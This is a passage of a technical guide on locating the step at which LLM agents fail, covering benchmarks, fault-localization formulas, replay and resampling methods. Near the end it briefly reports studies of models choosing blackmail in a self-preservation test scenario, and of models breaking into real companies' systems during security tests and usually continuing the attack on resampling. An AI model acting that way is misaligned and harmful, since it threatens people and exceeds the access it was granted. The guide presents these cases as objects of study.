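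Newer models are much better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, on Who&When traces. The models found the marked step in 43% to 52% of the short traces, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. The long-trace percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 traces, in which case the best and worst models differed by four traces.

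In an experiment in *DeFA* (2026), a model reading step by step named the exact step at fault in 27% of Who&When traces and came within three steps of it in 61%. A near miss can still help an investigator, but it helps less in short traces, because three steps either way can cover most of a nine-step run.

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it was given. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed traces with complete inputs. The best reader of recorded traces, an agent that could look up parts of the trace as needed, found 30% of the marked steps. It found only 17% without the inputs and the description of the system, which is a good reason to record the exact request at every step. Letting the reader rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy to 33%.

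Early errors were harder to find than late ones. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the reader found 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, offer an explanation they call downstream contamination. In one trace, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, and its failed attempts to recover looked worse than the click. Similarly, a model that reads a failed refund run could pick the confusion at step 8 instead of the mistake the agent made at step 3.

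Results also depend heavily on the setup. When *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna read traces step by step, accuracy ranged from 16% to 32% across parts of Who&When and TraceElephant. An investigator should therefore treat a trace reader's answers as suggestions and check them in other ways.

### When several steps are defensible answers

Suppose the refund agent opens an outdated page at step 3, copies its rule at step 5 without checking the date, and pays the wrong amount at step 7. Reviewers might disagree about whether to blame step 3, 5, or 7, because a correct action at any of them could have prevented the wrong payment.

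In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts read 289 traces and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16% were marked by all three experts, 28% by two, and 56% by only one. The annotators in the SymTrace study agreed far more often, in 74% of cases, but they each had to choose one step under a shared rule.

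In and colleagues argue that models looked bad at this task largely because benchmarks accepted only one answer. They asked each model for several readings and compared its ranking of steps with the experts', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the long traces, three readings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random guessing. Taking one reading each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and an open OpenAI model raised the score to 0.50. That is a reason to ask models from different companies and start with the steps that most of them name. But agreement with experts shows only that people and models find the same steps plausible, not that changing those steps would have prevented the failure.

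Another problem is that a reader can score well just by knowing where the marked steps tend to be. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human before finishing the job. For these runs, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. In three groups of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

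Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a stricter kind of decisive step in each failed run: the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step, though the share ranged from 0% to 87% across agents and tasks. On failures with such a step, the last-step rule performed close to chance.

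Accuracy figures should therefore be compared with the score of a simple position rule. On the short Who&When traces, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, so the newer models' 43% to 52% reflects real skill. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For one Qwen model, the classifier found 48% of the errors in the short traces, while the best prompt found 14%. They conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. That may be right, but classifiers trained on labelled traces could also have learned where the labels usually fall.

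### Counting events in failed and successful runs

Someone who reads only a failed trace can't tell whether a suspicious step is just as common in successful runs. Statistical fault localization, a method from software testing, makes that comparison. It records which lines of code each test runs, then ranks the lines by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. For an agent, an investigator can count events, such as opening a certain page, instead of lines of code.

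Suppose an event occurs in f of F failed runs and s of S successful runs. The Tarantula formula, which Jones and Harrold, in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, compared with other methods, turns these counts into a suspiciousness score:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + s/S)

The Ochiai formula is

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + s))

The square of the Ochiai score is the share of failed runs that contain the event, f/F, times the failure rate among runs with the event, f/(f + s). An event therefore scores high only if it is common in failed runs and uncommon in successful ones.

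Here are three events from the refund agent's second week:

| Event | Failed runs (of 48) | Successful runs (of 352) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying after a warning | 40 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Opening an outdated policy page | 35 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Issuing a refund | 48 | 300 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The agent issues a refund in every failed run, but this event scores lowest because most successful runs contain it too. The formulas rank these three events in the same order but score rare events very differently. A strange search query found in one failed run and no successful ones would get the maximum Tarantula score of 1 but an Ochiai score of only 0.14. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of these methods, reports that Ochiai is better at finding faults.

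The top-ranked event in the table is a symptom. The payment tool gives a warning when a refund doesn't match the order, so the wrong amount has already been sent by the time the agent retries at step 8. These scores measure association, and a consequence of an error can be more strongly associated with failure than the error's cause. Only 44% of the runs that opened the outdated page failed, but a wrong payment almost always led to a warning and a retry.

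### Failure, Context and Increase

Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, developed scores for programs with several unknown bugs, including bugs that cause a failure only some of the time. They found that looking for simple correlations with failure works poorly when there are several bugs. Their method records whether certain conditions are true at certain places in a program. For a condition P, it calculates:

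Failure(P) = the share of runs that failed among those in which P was true

Context(P) = the share of runs that failed among those that reached the place where the program checks P

Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

Suppose a program sets x to 0 whenever a variable f is empty, and then crashes because it uses f. "x is 0" is true in every crash, so its Failure score is 1. But every run that reaches that line was already going to crash, so its Context score is also 1 and its Increase is 0. "f is empty" gets a positive Increase because the program checks it before the crashing runs branch off from the successful ones.

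In the refund case, all 400 runs reach step 3, where the agent opens a page. The Context score for opening the outdated page is therefore 48/400, or 0.12. Its Failure score is 35/80, or 0.44, which gives an Increase of 0.32.

The agent can retry after a warning only if it gets one. Suppose 50 runs had a warning and 42 of them failed, so Context is 0.84. Of the 45 runs in which the agent retried, 40 failed, so Failure is 0.89 and Increase is 0.05. With so few runs, that is within sampling error. Liblit and colleagues discard conditions whose Increase isn't clearly above zero. That rule would remove both the retry and issuing a refund, which has an Increase of 0.02.

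This doesn't remove every symptom, because the warning is an event too. Only the 348 runs that issued a refund could produce the warning, and 48 of them failed, so its Context is 0.14. Its Failure score is 0.84, so its Increase is 0.70, well above the outdated page's. The formula doesn't account for the order of events, so the engineer has to use the traces to see that the warning comes after the payment and rule it out.

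Increase can also be high for an event that explains very few failures. If an event occurred in ten runs and five of those runs failed, its Increase would be 0.38, higher than the outdated page's, but it could account for at most 5 of the 48 failures. Liblit and colleagues therefore rank conditions by a combination of Increase and the number of failures in which the condition was true. They then set aside the runs in which the top-ranked condition was true and rank the remaining conditions again, which helps separate different bugs.

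Excluding the 80 runs that opened the outdated page leaves 320 runs, of which 13 failed. That is 4.1%, almost exactly the first week's failure rate. The page may therefore account for the whole rise, and the other 13 failures may have the same causes as the first week's.

### Rerunning one failed task to get something to compare

The shop has 400 runs of similar tasks, but someone investigating a single failure may have nothing to compare it with. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, present a tool called FAMAS that creates the missing runs:

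1. It reruns the failed task 20 times from the beginning.
2. A language model splits each log into chunks and rewrites every record as an agent, an action and the resulting state.
3. FAMAS sorts these records by agent, and the model groups together those that mean the same thing.
4. It counts how often each group occurs in each run, scores the groups and names the one with the highest score.

In one example, an agent had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. It used a poor search description at steps 3 and 21. A model that read the trace attributed the failure to an unsuccessful attempt to open a file, where the log contained the word "Error". In four more runs, the two that failed included the same kind of search, and the two that succeeded used a better one.

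FAMAS calculates its score as

score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K is based on an older formula called Kulczynski2:

K = ½ × [f/(f + u) + f/(f + s)]

Here, f is the number of failed runs with the action, u the number of failed runs without it, and s the number of successful runs with it. K is therefore the average of the two shares that Ochiai multiplies. FAMAS changes the counts f and s so that a run in which the action occurs n times adds 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1. This gives less weight to actions that every run repeats, such as planning.

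The next two terms keep FAMAS from overlooking rarely active agents. β is the action's share of everything its agent did across all runs. γ is the share of runs involving that agent in which the action occurred.

The last term rewards repetition in the original failed run. If the action occurred n₀ times there,

α = 1 + log(n₀) / log(1/0.9)

α has a much larger effect than the other terms. It is 1 for an action that occurs once and 7.6 for one that occurs twice, while K can't exceed 1 and (1 + β)(1 + γ) can't exceed 4. Giving repetition this much weight helps when an agent keeps making the same mistake, as in the fish bag example. But it could also lead FAMAS to identify repeated attempts to recover from an earlier mistake as the cause of the failure.

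Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When:

| Method | Faulty actions found |
|---|---|
| FAMAS | 29.35% |
| FAMAS with the Ochiai formula | 21.74% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, given the correct answer to the task | 19.68% |
| Random choice | 14.36% |
| FAMAS with the Tarantula formula | 2.17% |

Tarantula does so badly because it needs successful runs to compare with the failures. If every rerun fails, it scores all the actions the same, and the test counted ties as wrong. Ochiai can still rank the actions in that situation, but only by how regularly they occur in the failures, which could just pick out routine steps.

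A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, with short traces taking 38 minutes and long ones 248. Rerunning the tasks and processing the logs took up almost all of that time. FAMAS found an average of 54 of the 184 faulty actions with 20 reruns and 46 with five, so someone with little time could get most of the benefit from a few reruns.

The comparison with GPT-4o probably favors FAMAS slightly. FAMAS gets credit for naming the right group of equivalent actions, even if that group occurs at several steps, while a model reading the trace has to name the exact step. Ge and colleagues also tried different versions of the formula on the same 184 traces, so its settings may suit this benchmark especially well. Without the terms they added to Kulczynski2, the formula found 39 faulty actions.

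Trace readers have also improved since then. On the short traces, FAMAS found 24% of the faulty actions, about half the share found by the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested. On the long traces, FAMAS found 41%, slightly more than the best of those models, though the models were tested on only part of the benchmark.

A more serious problem is that the reruns used a different model, so FAMAS used one agent's behaviour to explain another's failure. The automatically generated systems in Who&When, which make up 126 of the 184 cases, originally ran on GPT-4o. Ge and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B for the reruns because it was cheaper and they could run it locally.

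Rerunning the task with a different model can still work if the task itself makes a certain mistake likely, such as a vague search that brings back the wrong paper. But suppose GPT-4o failed because of an unlucky draw, while Qwen usually fails on the same task because it can't read a file. FAMAS might then identify the file-reading step as the cause. The 29.35% therefore doesn't measure how well the method works when the reruns use the original model, and it might work better. The refund shop should use the same model, settings and policy pages for its reruns.

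### Counting mistakes that the agent repaired

An agent sometimes makes a mistake, notices it and still finishes the task. Because the run succeeds, the usual counts make everything in it look less suspect, including the mistake. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillMorph, a system that corrects for this. SkillMorph looks for faults in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of work.

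SkillMorph runs each task three times and groups equivalent actions. If a run fails, every action in it counts as failure evidence, as usual. If a run succeeds, a language model uses the few steps before and after each action to judge whether the action introduced an error. If it did, the action counts as failure evidence even though the agent later recovered. SkillMorph adds up the counts across tasks and ranks the actions with the Ochiai formula. It also adjusts the counts according to whether failures associated with an action became more or less common after the last edit to the skill.

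Suppose that in 15 of the 45 successful refund runs that opened the outdated page, the agent started to apply its rule and then noticed the date. The page would now have failure evidence from 50 runs and success evidence from 30. The total number of runs with failure evidence would rise from 48 to 63. The page's Ochiai score would be

50 / √(63 × 80) ≈ 0.70

instead of 0.56. The retry's score would fall from 0.86 to 0.75, assuming its own counts stayed the same, so the cause and the symptom would be much closer together.

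In one of SkillMorph's test cases, an agent put a document into a temporary database through one connection and then searched for it through another, which had no access to the data. SkillMorph traced the failure to a reference file that lacked a rule to use a single connection, and added the rule. On 490 programming tasks that SkillMorph had not used for its edits, the share that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 68.0% to 88.4%.

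This large improvement comes from the whole process of finding and rewriting faulty instructions. Comparing repeated runs of the same task accounts for a small part of it, since the share still reached 84.9% when the analysis used only one run per task. No tested variant left out the correction for repaired mistakes, so its contribution is unknown.

### Where the counts can mislead

Unlike a line of code, which is the same in every run, an agent's third step may be a search in one run and a page visit in another. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions count as the same event, and that decision affects the scores. If the engineer treats opening any policy page as one event, it occurs in all 400 runs and has an Ochiai score of 0.35. If she treats each page separately, the outdated page's score rises to 0.56. But if she treats every differently worded search query as a separate event,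 most will occur only once, and none of those can score above 0.14. Whoever groups the actions should do it without knowing which runs failed, because otherwise they may choose a grouping that raises the score of a step they already suspect.

Rare failures leave too few failed runs to count. If a task fails 4% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 20 reruns will succeed. If they do, the investigator has only the original failed trace, and anything unusual in it looks suspicious. Combining runs from many tickets gives more failures to study, but the tickets may differ in ways that matter.

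For example, the outdated page would get a high score without doing any harm if the agent mostly opened it on complicated tickets. The engineer ran each ticket ten times, so she can check this by comparing runs on the same ticket. If the agent fails more often on runs where it opens the page, the ticket's difficulty can't explain the difference. This works only for tickets on which the agent opens the page in some runs but not others.

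Even on the same ticket, an earlier decision might lead to both the outdated page and the failure. The query the agent chose at step 2 could retrieve the outdated page along with another page that actually causes the failure. To test whether the outdated page matters, the engineer has to change it and leave the rest of the context unchanged.

The counts are least helpful when the agent fails because it didn't do something. If it never checks the date on the policy page, the failed runs contain no faulty action to count. Ordinary software tests have a similar problem. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) explains that a test that stops at its first failed check never runs the code after it. If no other test runs that code, the code gets an Ochiai score of 0 even if it contains a fault.

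The engineer can partly solve this by counting missing actions. She lists the actions that most successful runs contain and treats the lack of each one as an event, so "did not check the date" gets a score like any other event. But a run that stopped at step 4 lacks every later action, and she can't tell from the counts which of them mattered. For those runs, she should compare only the steps before the agent stopped.

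## Replaying from a chosen step to find where the run was lost

The rankings show which events correlate with failure, but only an experiment can show whether changing a step would have changed the outcome. The engineer can replay a failed run up to a chosen step, let the model decide again, and see whether the run still fails. She has to repeat this many times from the same step, because one attempt is as uninformative as any other single rerun.

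### Redrawing one decision many times

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah published in June 2026, treats a run as a chain of causes, with each decision and tool result affecting the next decision. At the end, a function supplied by the user scores the outcome. An investigator can intervene anywhere in the chain and let the agent carry on live from there. The tool offers five interventions:

| Intervention | Example from the refund agent |
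|---|---|
| Draw the action again from the same context | Let the agent write down the rule again at step 5 |
| Replace the action | Write down the correct rule for it |
| Replace the tool result | Return the current policy page at step 3 |
| Edit the context | Delete a line of the instructions before step 5 |
| Change the model | Let a larger model take over from step 5 |

Resampling changes only the random draw, so it measures how much the outcome still depended on chance when the agent reached the chosen step.

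In one failed run from the refund agent's second week, the agent opened the outdated policy page at step 3, wrote down its rule at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 7. The engineer resamples each of the nine steps 50 times. Resampling any one of steps 1 to 5 leads to failure about 22 times in 50 (Wilson interval 31% to 58%), while resampling any later step leads to failure all 50 times (93% to 100%).

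### Why early steps look guilty

Replaying from step 1, where the agent reads the ticket, fixes more than half of the runs, and so does replaying from step 5, where it writes down the rule. But the runs replayed from step 1 succeed because they also make a new decision at step 5. Replaying from any harmless step before the real mistake will have the same effect, so these rates alone don't show which step caused the failure.

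Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step at which deciding again still gives the run a chance of success. A step's effect is the difference between the original outcome, a failure, and the failure rate after resampling. The point of commitment is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the refund run, this is step 5, because the agent never recovers once it has written down the wrong rule.

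The same data can show how much each step contributed. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(t) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the situation after step t. Then

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Resampling step 1 measures V(0), resampling step 2 measures V(1), and so on. In the refund run, V stays at about 0.56 up to V(4) and is 0 from V(5) onward, so the entire drop is at step 5. Each step is compared only with its neighbour, so a later drop is not attributed to step 1.

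These differences are noisier than the rates themselves. With 50 runs per step and a failure rate of 44%, the typical error in the difference between neighbouring steps is about 10 percentage points, so a drop of 56 points is unmistakable, but five drops of 10 points each would be hard to tell from noise.

### How a lucky run can move the answer

Suppose two of the 50 runs redrawn at step 6 had succeeded, perhaps because the agent opened the policy page again. The Wilson interval for 48 failures in 50 is 87% to 99%. That excludes certain failure, so the point of commitment would move from step 5 to step 6. Even one success would move it, because the Wilson interval reaches 100% only if every run fails. Shah also computes a bootstrap interval for the effect by resampling the 50 results many times. That interval is less sensitive, but four successes would also move the point of commitment.

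Extra runs don't help, because they make the point of commitment seem later. If the agent recovers from step 8 only 1% of the time, 50 attempts have about a 39% chance of including at least one recovery, and 500 attempts have about a 99% chance.

It makes more sense to ask when the chance of success became negligible. Shen and colleagues look for a "point of no return", the earliest point from which the upper confidence bound on the chance of success stays below 15%. With two successes in 50, the bound is about 11%, so the refund run would still count as lost after step 5. The 15% limit is arbitrary, but it's explicit, and an investigator can adjust it to how serious a failure would be.

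### What resampling finds in real runs

Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks. To study intermittent failures, they selected the tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, which left only 21. They replayed 47 failed runs from many steps.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop in the chance of success. In one of these, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and focused on the wrong part of the program. Of the 32 continuations started from just before that step, 9 succeeded, but none started from just after it did. In the other 30 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, so no single step can be identified as the one where the run went wrong.

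The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Of the steps with the largest drop, 81% only read something, which is only slightly more than the 75% of all steps that were reads.

The researchers also had four language models read the traces and mark the first mistake. They tested 95 of the marked steps by resampling from before and after each one, and found no drop in the chance of success at 64 of them. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, the test could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points, but it would rarely miss a collapse like the one at step 5 of the refund run.

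Even with a lot of data, the exact step is hard to identify. When Shen and colleagues simulated their whole procedure on the measured curves, it identified the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They consider the point of no return more reliable. Part of any late drop may come from the limit of 100 steps per run, because each continuation gets only the steps that remain, and 31% of continuations ran out.

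### Mistakes that cause a failure only together

Suppose the refund agent makes a wrong payment only if it both writes down the wrong rule at step 5 and skips a check at step 6. Resampling one step at a time can't properly divide the responsibility between the two steps.

Shah tested this on a synthetic model with two such steps and a third that has no effect. The published figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. If we keep both mistakes, the run always fails. If we keep one and redraw the other, the failure rate is 0.3, and if we redraw both, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Keeping both mistakes rather than redrawing both steps therefore raises the failure rate by 0.91.

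How much one mistake contributes depends on whether we keep or redraw the other. If we keep the other, this mistake raises the failure rate from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.70. If we redraw the other, this mistake raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of only 0.21. Crediting both mistakes with 0.70 would give 1.40, which is more than the total.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a step's contribution over every order in which one could add the steps. With two steps there are two orders, so each step gets

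½ × (0.70 + 0.21) = 0.455

and the two values add up to 0.91. Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third, with a sum of 0.909.

This takes many runs for a real agent, even though the tool samples random orders instead of trying all of them. Sampling 20 orders of the refund agent's nine steps, with 50 runs for each combination, would take about 9,000 runs. Some combinations also make little sense. If the agent opens a different page at step 3 and the tool then forces it to write down the original rule at step 5, the run contains a decision the agent might never have made.

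Both of Shah's validation tests used synthetic models with a known answer. They show that the estimates are correct when the assumptions hold, but not how well the tool works on real agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) adds that Shah doesn't report how often a replay matches the live run.

### The decisive step and the text that misled it

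The agent committed to the wrong answer at step 5, but the wrong rule came from the page it opened at step 3. Resampling step 3 doesn't help because the agent nearly always opens the same page on this ticket. Resampling compares an action with what the agent usually does in the same situation, so it can't reveal a mistake the agent always makes.

For the same reason, replaying can't show which text caused the failures. All 50 runs redrawn at step 5 have the same ticket, page and instructions in their context. In the 22 that failed, the agent copied the outdated rule again, and in the 28 that succeeded, it noticed the date on the page. The engineer now knows that the outcome depends on how the agent reads the page, and that the agent misreads it 44% of the time. To find out whether the page is causing the failures, she has to replace it and resample step 5.

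### Comparing a correction with a placebo

If the engineer thinks she knows what the agent should have done, she can substitute that action and let the run continue. But some runs will succeed whatever she changes, so she needs a control.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built around such a control. It uses a simulated back office in which agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as outdated policies and customers with the same name. After an agent fails, another model reads the whole trace, learns that the run failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action. The benchmark restores the environment to its state just before that step, checking that every earlier tool result matches the recording exactly. It then carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent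 finish on its own. The score is

causal repair = (1/k) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y(t, aₜ)

Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action and aₜ is the original action. Each sum covers k = 5 continuations. The second term is the paired placebo, which replays the original action at the same step to show how often the run recovers without a correction.

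Suppose someone blames the refund agent's search at step 2 and suggests a different query, which returns the same pages. The run then succeeds in 28 of 50 continuations with the new query and about 28 of 50 with the original, so the causal repair is zero even though more than half of the continuations succeed. If the agent writes down the correct rule at step 5, the run might succeed in 48 of 50 continuations, compared with none for the original action, which is a causal repair of 96 percentage points.

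The benchmark's results show that raw success rates can mislead. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, but the score after subtracting the placebo was −0.6 points.

They tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't show which model is best. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4. Five of the failures weren't repaired by any model, possibly because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

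Naming the last step did badly here, although it works very well on some benchmarks with human labels. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one. The last step can still be the right choice. A model chose it freely in 117 cases, and 90% of those continuations succeeded. Canale and Soulis explain that these runs lacked only one final action.

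They point out that a successful repair doesn't identify the original mistake, because correcting a later step can also save the run. A model that can diagnose a failure afterwards also might not have been able to prevent it. On the same 62 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse when it had to watch the run live and step in before a harmful action, although three other models showed no clear difference.

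The main limitation for someone investigating an intermittent failure is how the runs were chosen. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then replayed the agent's original action five times just before its first irreversible action, and dropped the run if more than one continuation succeeded. Of 124 failures, 62 passed both filters. A task with a 4% failure rate would fail again in at least one of two further attempts only about 8% of the time, so the benchmark contains few such failures and its scores are weak evidence about them. In a pilot with a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced three recurring failures, and the second filter removed all of them.

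The placebo is also too weak a control for intermittent failures. At step 5 of the refund run, resampling (letting the agent decide again) succeeds in 28 of 50 continuations, while the placebo never succeeds. A diagnosis that did no better than resampling would therefore score 56 points above the placebo. The engineer should also compare her correction with resampling at the same step, a control that the SymTrace repairs lacked too.

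### Finding the words at which responses diverge

A single step may contain pages of reasoning, and researchers have used resampling to find the part that decides the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-3.5's responses one token at a time. At each position, the researchers substituted other likely tokens and had the model complete the response several times. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all completions gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some such shifts occurred at punctuation marks, so finding the token doesn't necessarily explain the mistake.

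Sentences are easier to interpret. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten mathematics problems that a small open model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. They drew 100 continuations from just before each sentence and compared the final answers with those the model gave when it kept the sentence. They counted only continuations in which the new sentence meant something different, because a paraphrase doesn't test whether the original mattered. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier conclusion influenced the answer more than sentences that did calculations, which often just followed from an earlier plan.

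Removing a sentence once may not be enough. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that the removed content often comes back later in the response, so they kept resampling until it no longer did. They used this method on a test scenario in which models blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail.

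They also compared ways of inserting new sentences. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other responses had small, unstable effects, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point had larger ones. So if the refund engineer writes the correct rule herself at step 5 and the agent ignores it, the rule might still matter. She would do better to take the wording from one of the 28 successful redraws.

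Testing only the places where the model was uncertain about the next token saves runs, but it can select places that don't affect the outcome. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a long solution to a geometry problem in which the chance of a correct answer varied early on and then settled at 100%. Six of the ten points selected for high token uncertainty were in the settled part, where the model was only choosing between equivalent wordings.

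These methods need a model that shows its reasoning and can continue from the middle of a response. Bigelow and colleagues' method also needs token probabilities. Many hosted models don't expose their reasoning, so the refund engineer may be able to redraw all of step 5 but not a sentence within it.

### What the experiments cost

Resampling all nine steps of the refund run 50 times takes 450 continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so the total is 2,250 decisions, as many as in 250 full runs. The engineer can avoid most of this work by searching from the middle. She resamples step 5 and finds that the run can still succeed. She then resamples step 7, finds that it can't, and resamples step 6. This takes 150 continuations, or 600 decisions. The shortcut is reliable only if the chance of success never rises later in the run, which was true of nearly all the runs Shen and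 colleagues measured.

Longer runs need more continuations. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 for each failed run, and the runs were typically dozens of steps long. They began with eight continuations at every fifth step or so, then searched between neighbouring tested steps whose success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points. ReplayRCA used 6,258 continuations and about 66,000 model calls in total. Working sentence by sentence takes even more, because the responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, and 100 continuations for each sentence comes to about 14,000 for one response.

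Someone with many failed runs can spread the cost. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, train agents with a method that predicts how much each decision mattered, replays a random sample of decisions, and corrects the predictions:

estimate = d + (S/q) × (D − d)

Here, d is the prediction, D is the difference that the replay measured, q is the probability of choosing that decision for replay, and S is 1 if it was chosen and 0 if not. Suppose the prediction is 0.1, one decision in four gets a replay, and the replay shows a difference of 1. The estimate is then 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.7, which is impossible for a single decision. The errors cancel out over many decisions, so the method can show which kinds of step matter on average, but it can't explain why a particular customer got the wrong refund.

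### When replay is impossible or misleading

Some runs can't be restored. Shen and colleagues tried to rebuild 94 runs by repeating the recorded commands, and 24 of them produced different output, such as values that change every time. They dropped those runs, which is reasonable for a study of the agent's decisions. But an investigator who does the same may discard failures that a changing tool caused.

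In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by executing the recorded code again. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the recording. All 41 runs with at most one login matched, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did, mostly because the login tokens had different expiry times. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 runs matched. Most of the runs that hadn't matched before had still ended in the same final state, so the strict comparison had rejected many runs over differences that didn't change the outcome. A live agent would have read the changed text, though, and might have reacted to it.

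Comparing replays only with each other can miss an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original run.

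The refund engineer can make a similar check before she trusts her results. Resampling step 1 should produce about the same failure rate as fresh runs on the same ticket, with the same pages and order data. If it doesn't, the replay is changing the agent's behaviour. Shen and colleagues made this comparison for five of their runs and found no significant difference in any of them.

When repeating the original actions would be unsafe, another model can simulate the tool results. In September 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. One model had stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real. The investigators resampled from points in its transcript, with another Claude model simulating the tool results, and in most continuations the model kept attacking. They concluded that stopping may have been luck.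 But they cautioned that the simulation couldn't fully reproduce the original environment, and that harmful actions already in the transcript may have made the model more likely to continue.

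## Testing whether the context or the tools trigger the failure

To test whether the outdated page causes the failures, the refund engineer can now change that page and nothing else. The same method works for any other part of the context and for the tools, and published experiments suggest what to try first.

### Information that arrives in pieces

A context can lower a model's average results or make them vary more from run to run. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tried to measure these two effects separately. They split the instructions for 600 tasks, such as writing a function or solving an arithmetic problem, into single facts. A simulated user gave the model either the whole instruction at once or one fact per message. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times under each condition.

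Performance fell by 39% on average when the facts arrived one at a time. When the simulated user listed the same facts in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the facts explains little of the drop. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

Laban and colleagues define ability as a model's 90th-percentile score on a task, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The distinction is less clear-cut for tasks that a model either passes or fails, because a drop in the success rate from 100% to 50% leaves ability unchanged and raises unreliability from 0 to its maximum. The result does show that models could often still do the task, as in an intermittent failure. Setting the temperature to 0 helped little.

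The effect persists in newer models, though it seems smaller. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with models that looked up documents before answering. Unreliability rose by 47%, while ability fell by only 1.9 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna's average score dropped by 5.4 points and Gemma-4-31B's by 0.7. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra training closed 75% to 100% of the gap on arithmetic problems, so the weakness isn't inherent in language models.

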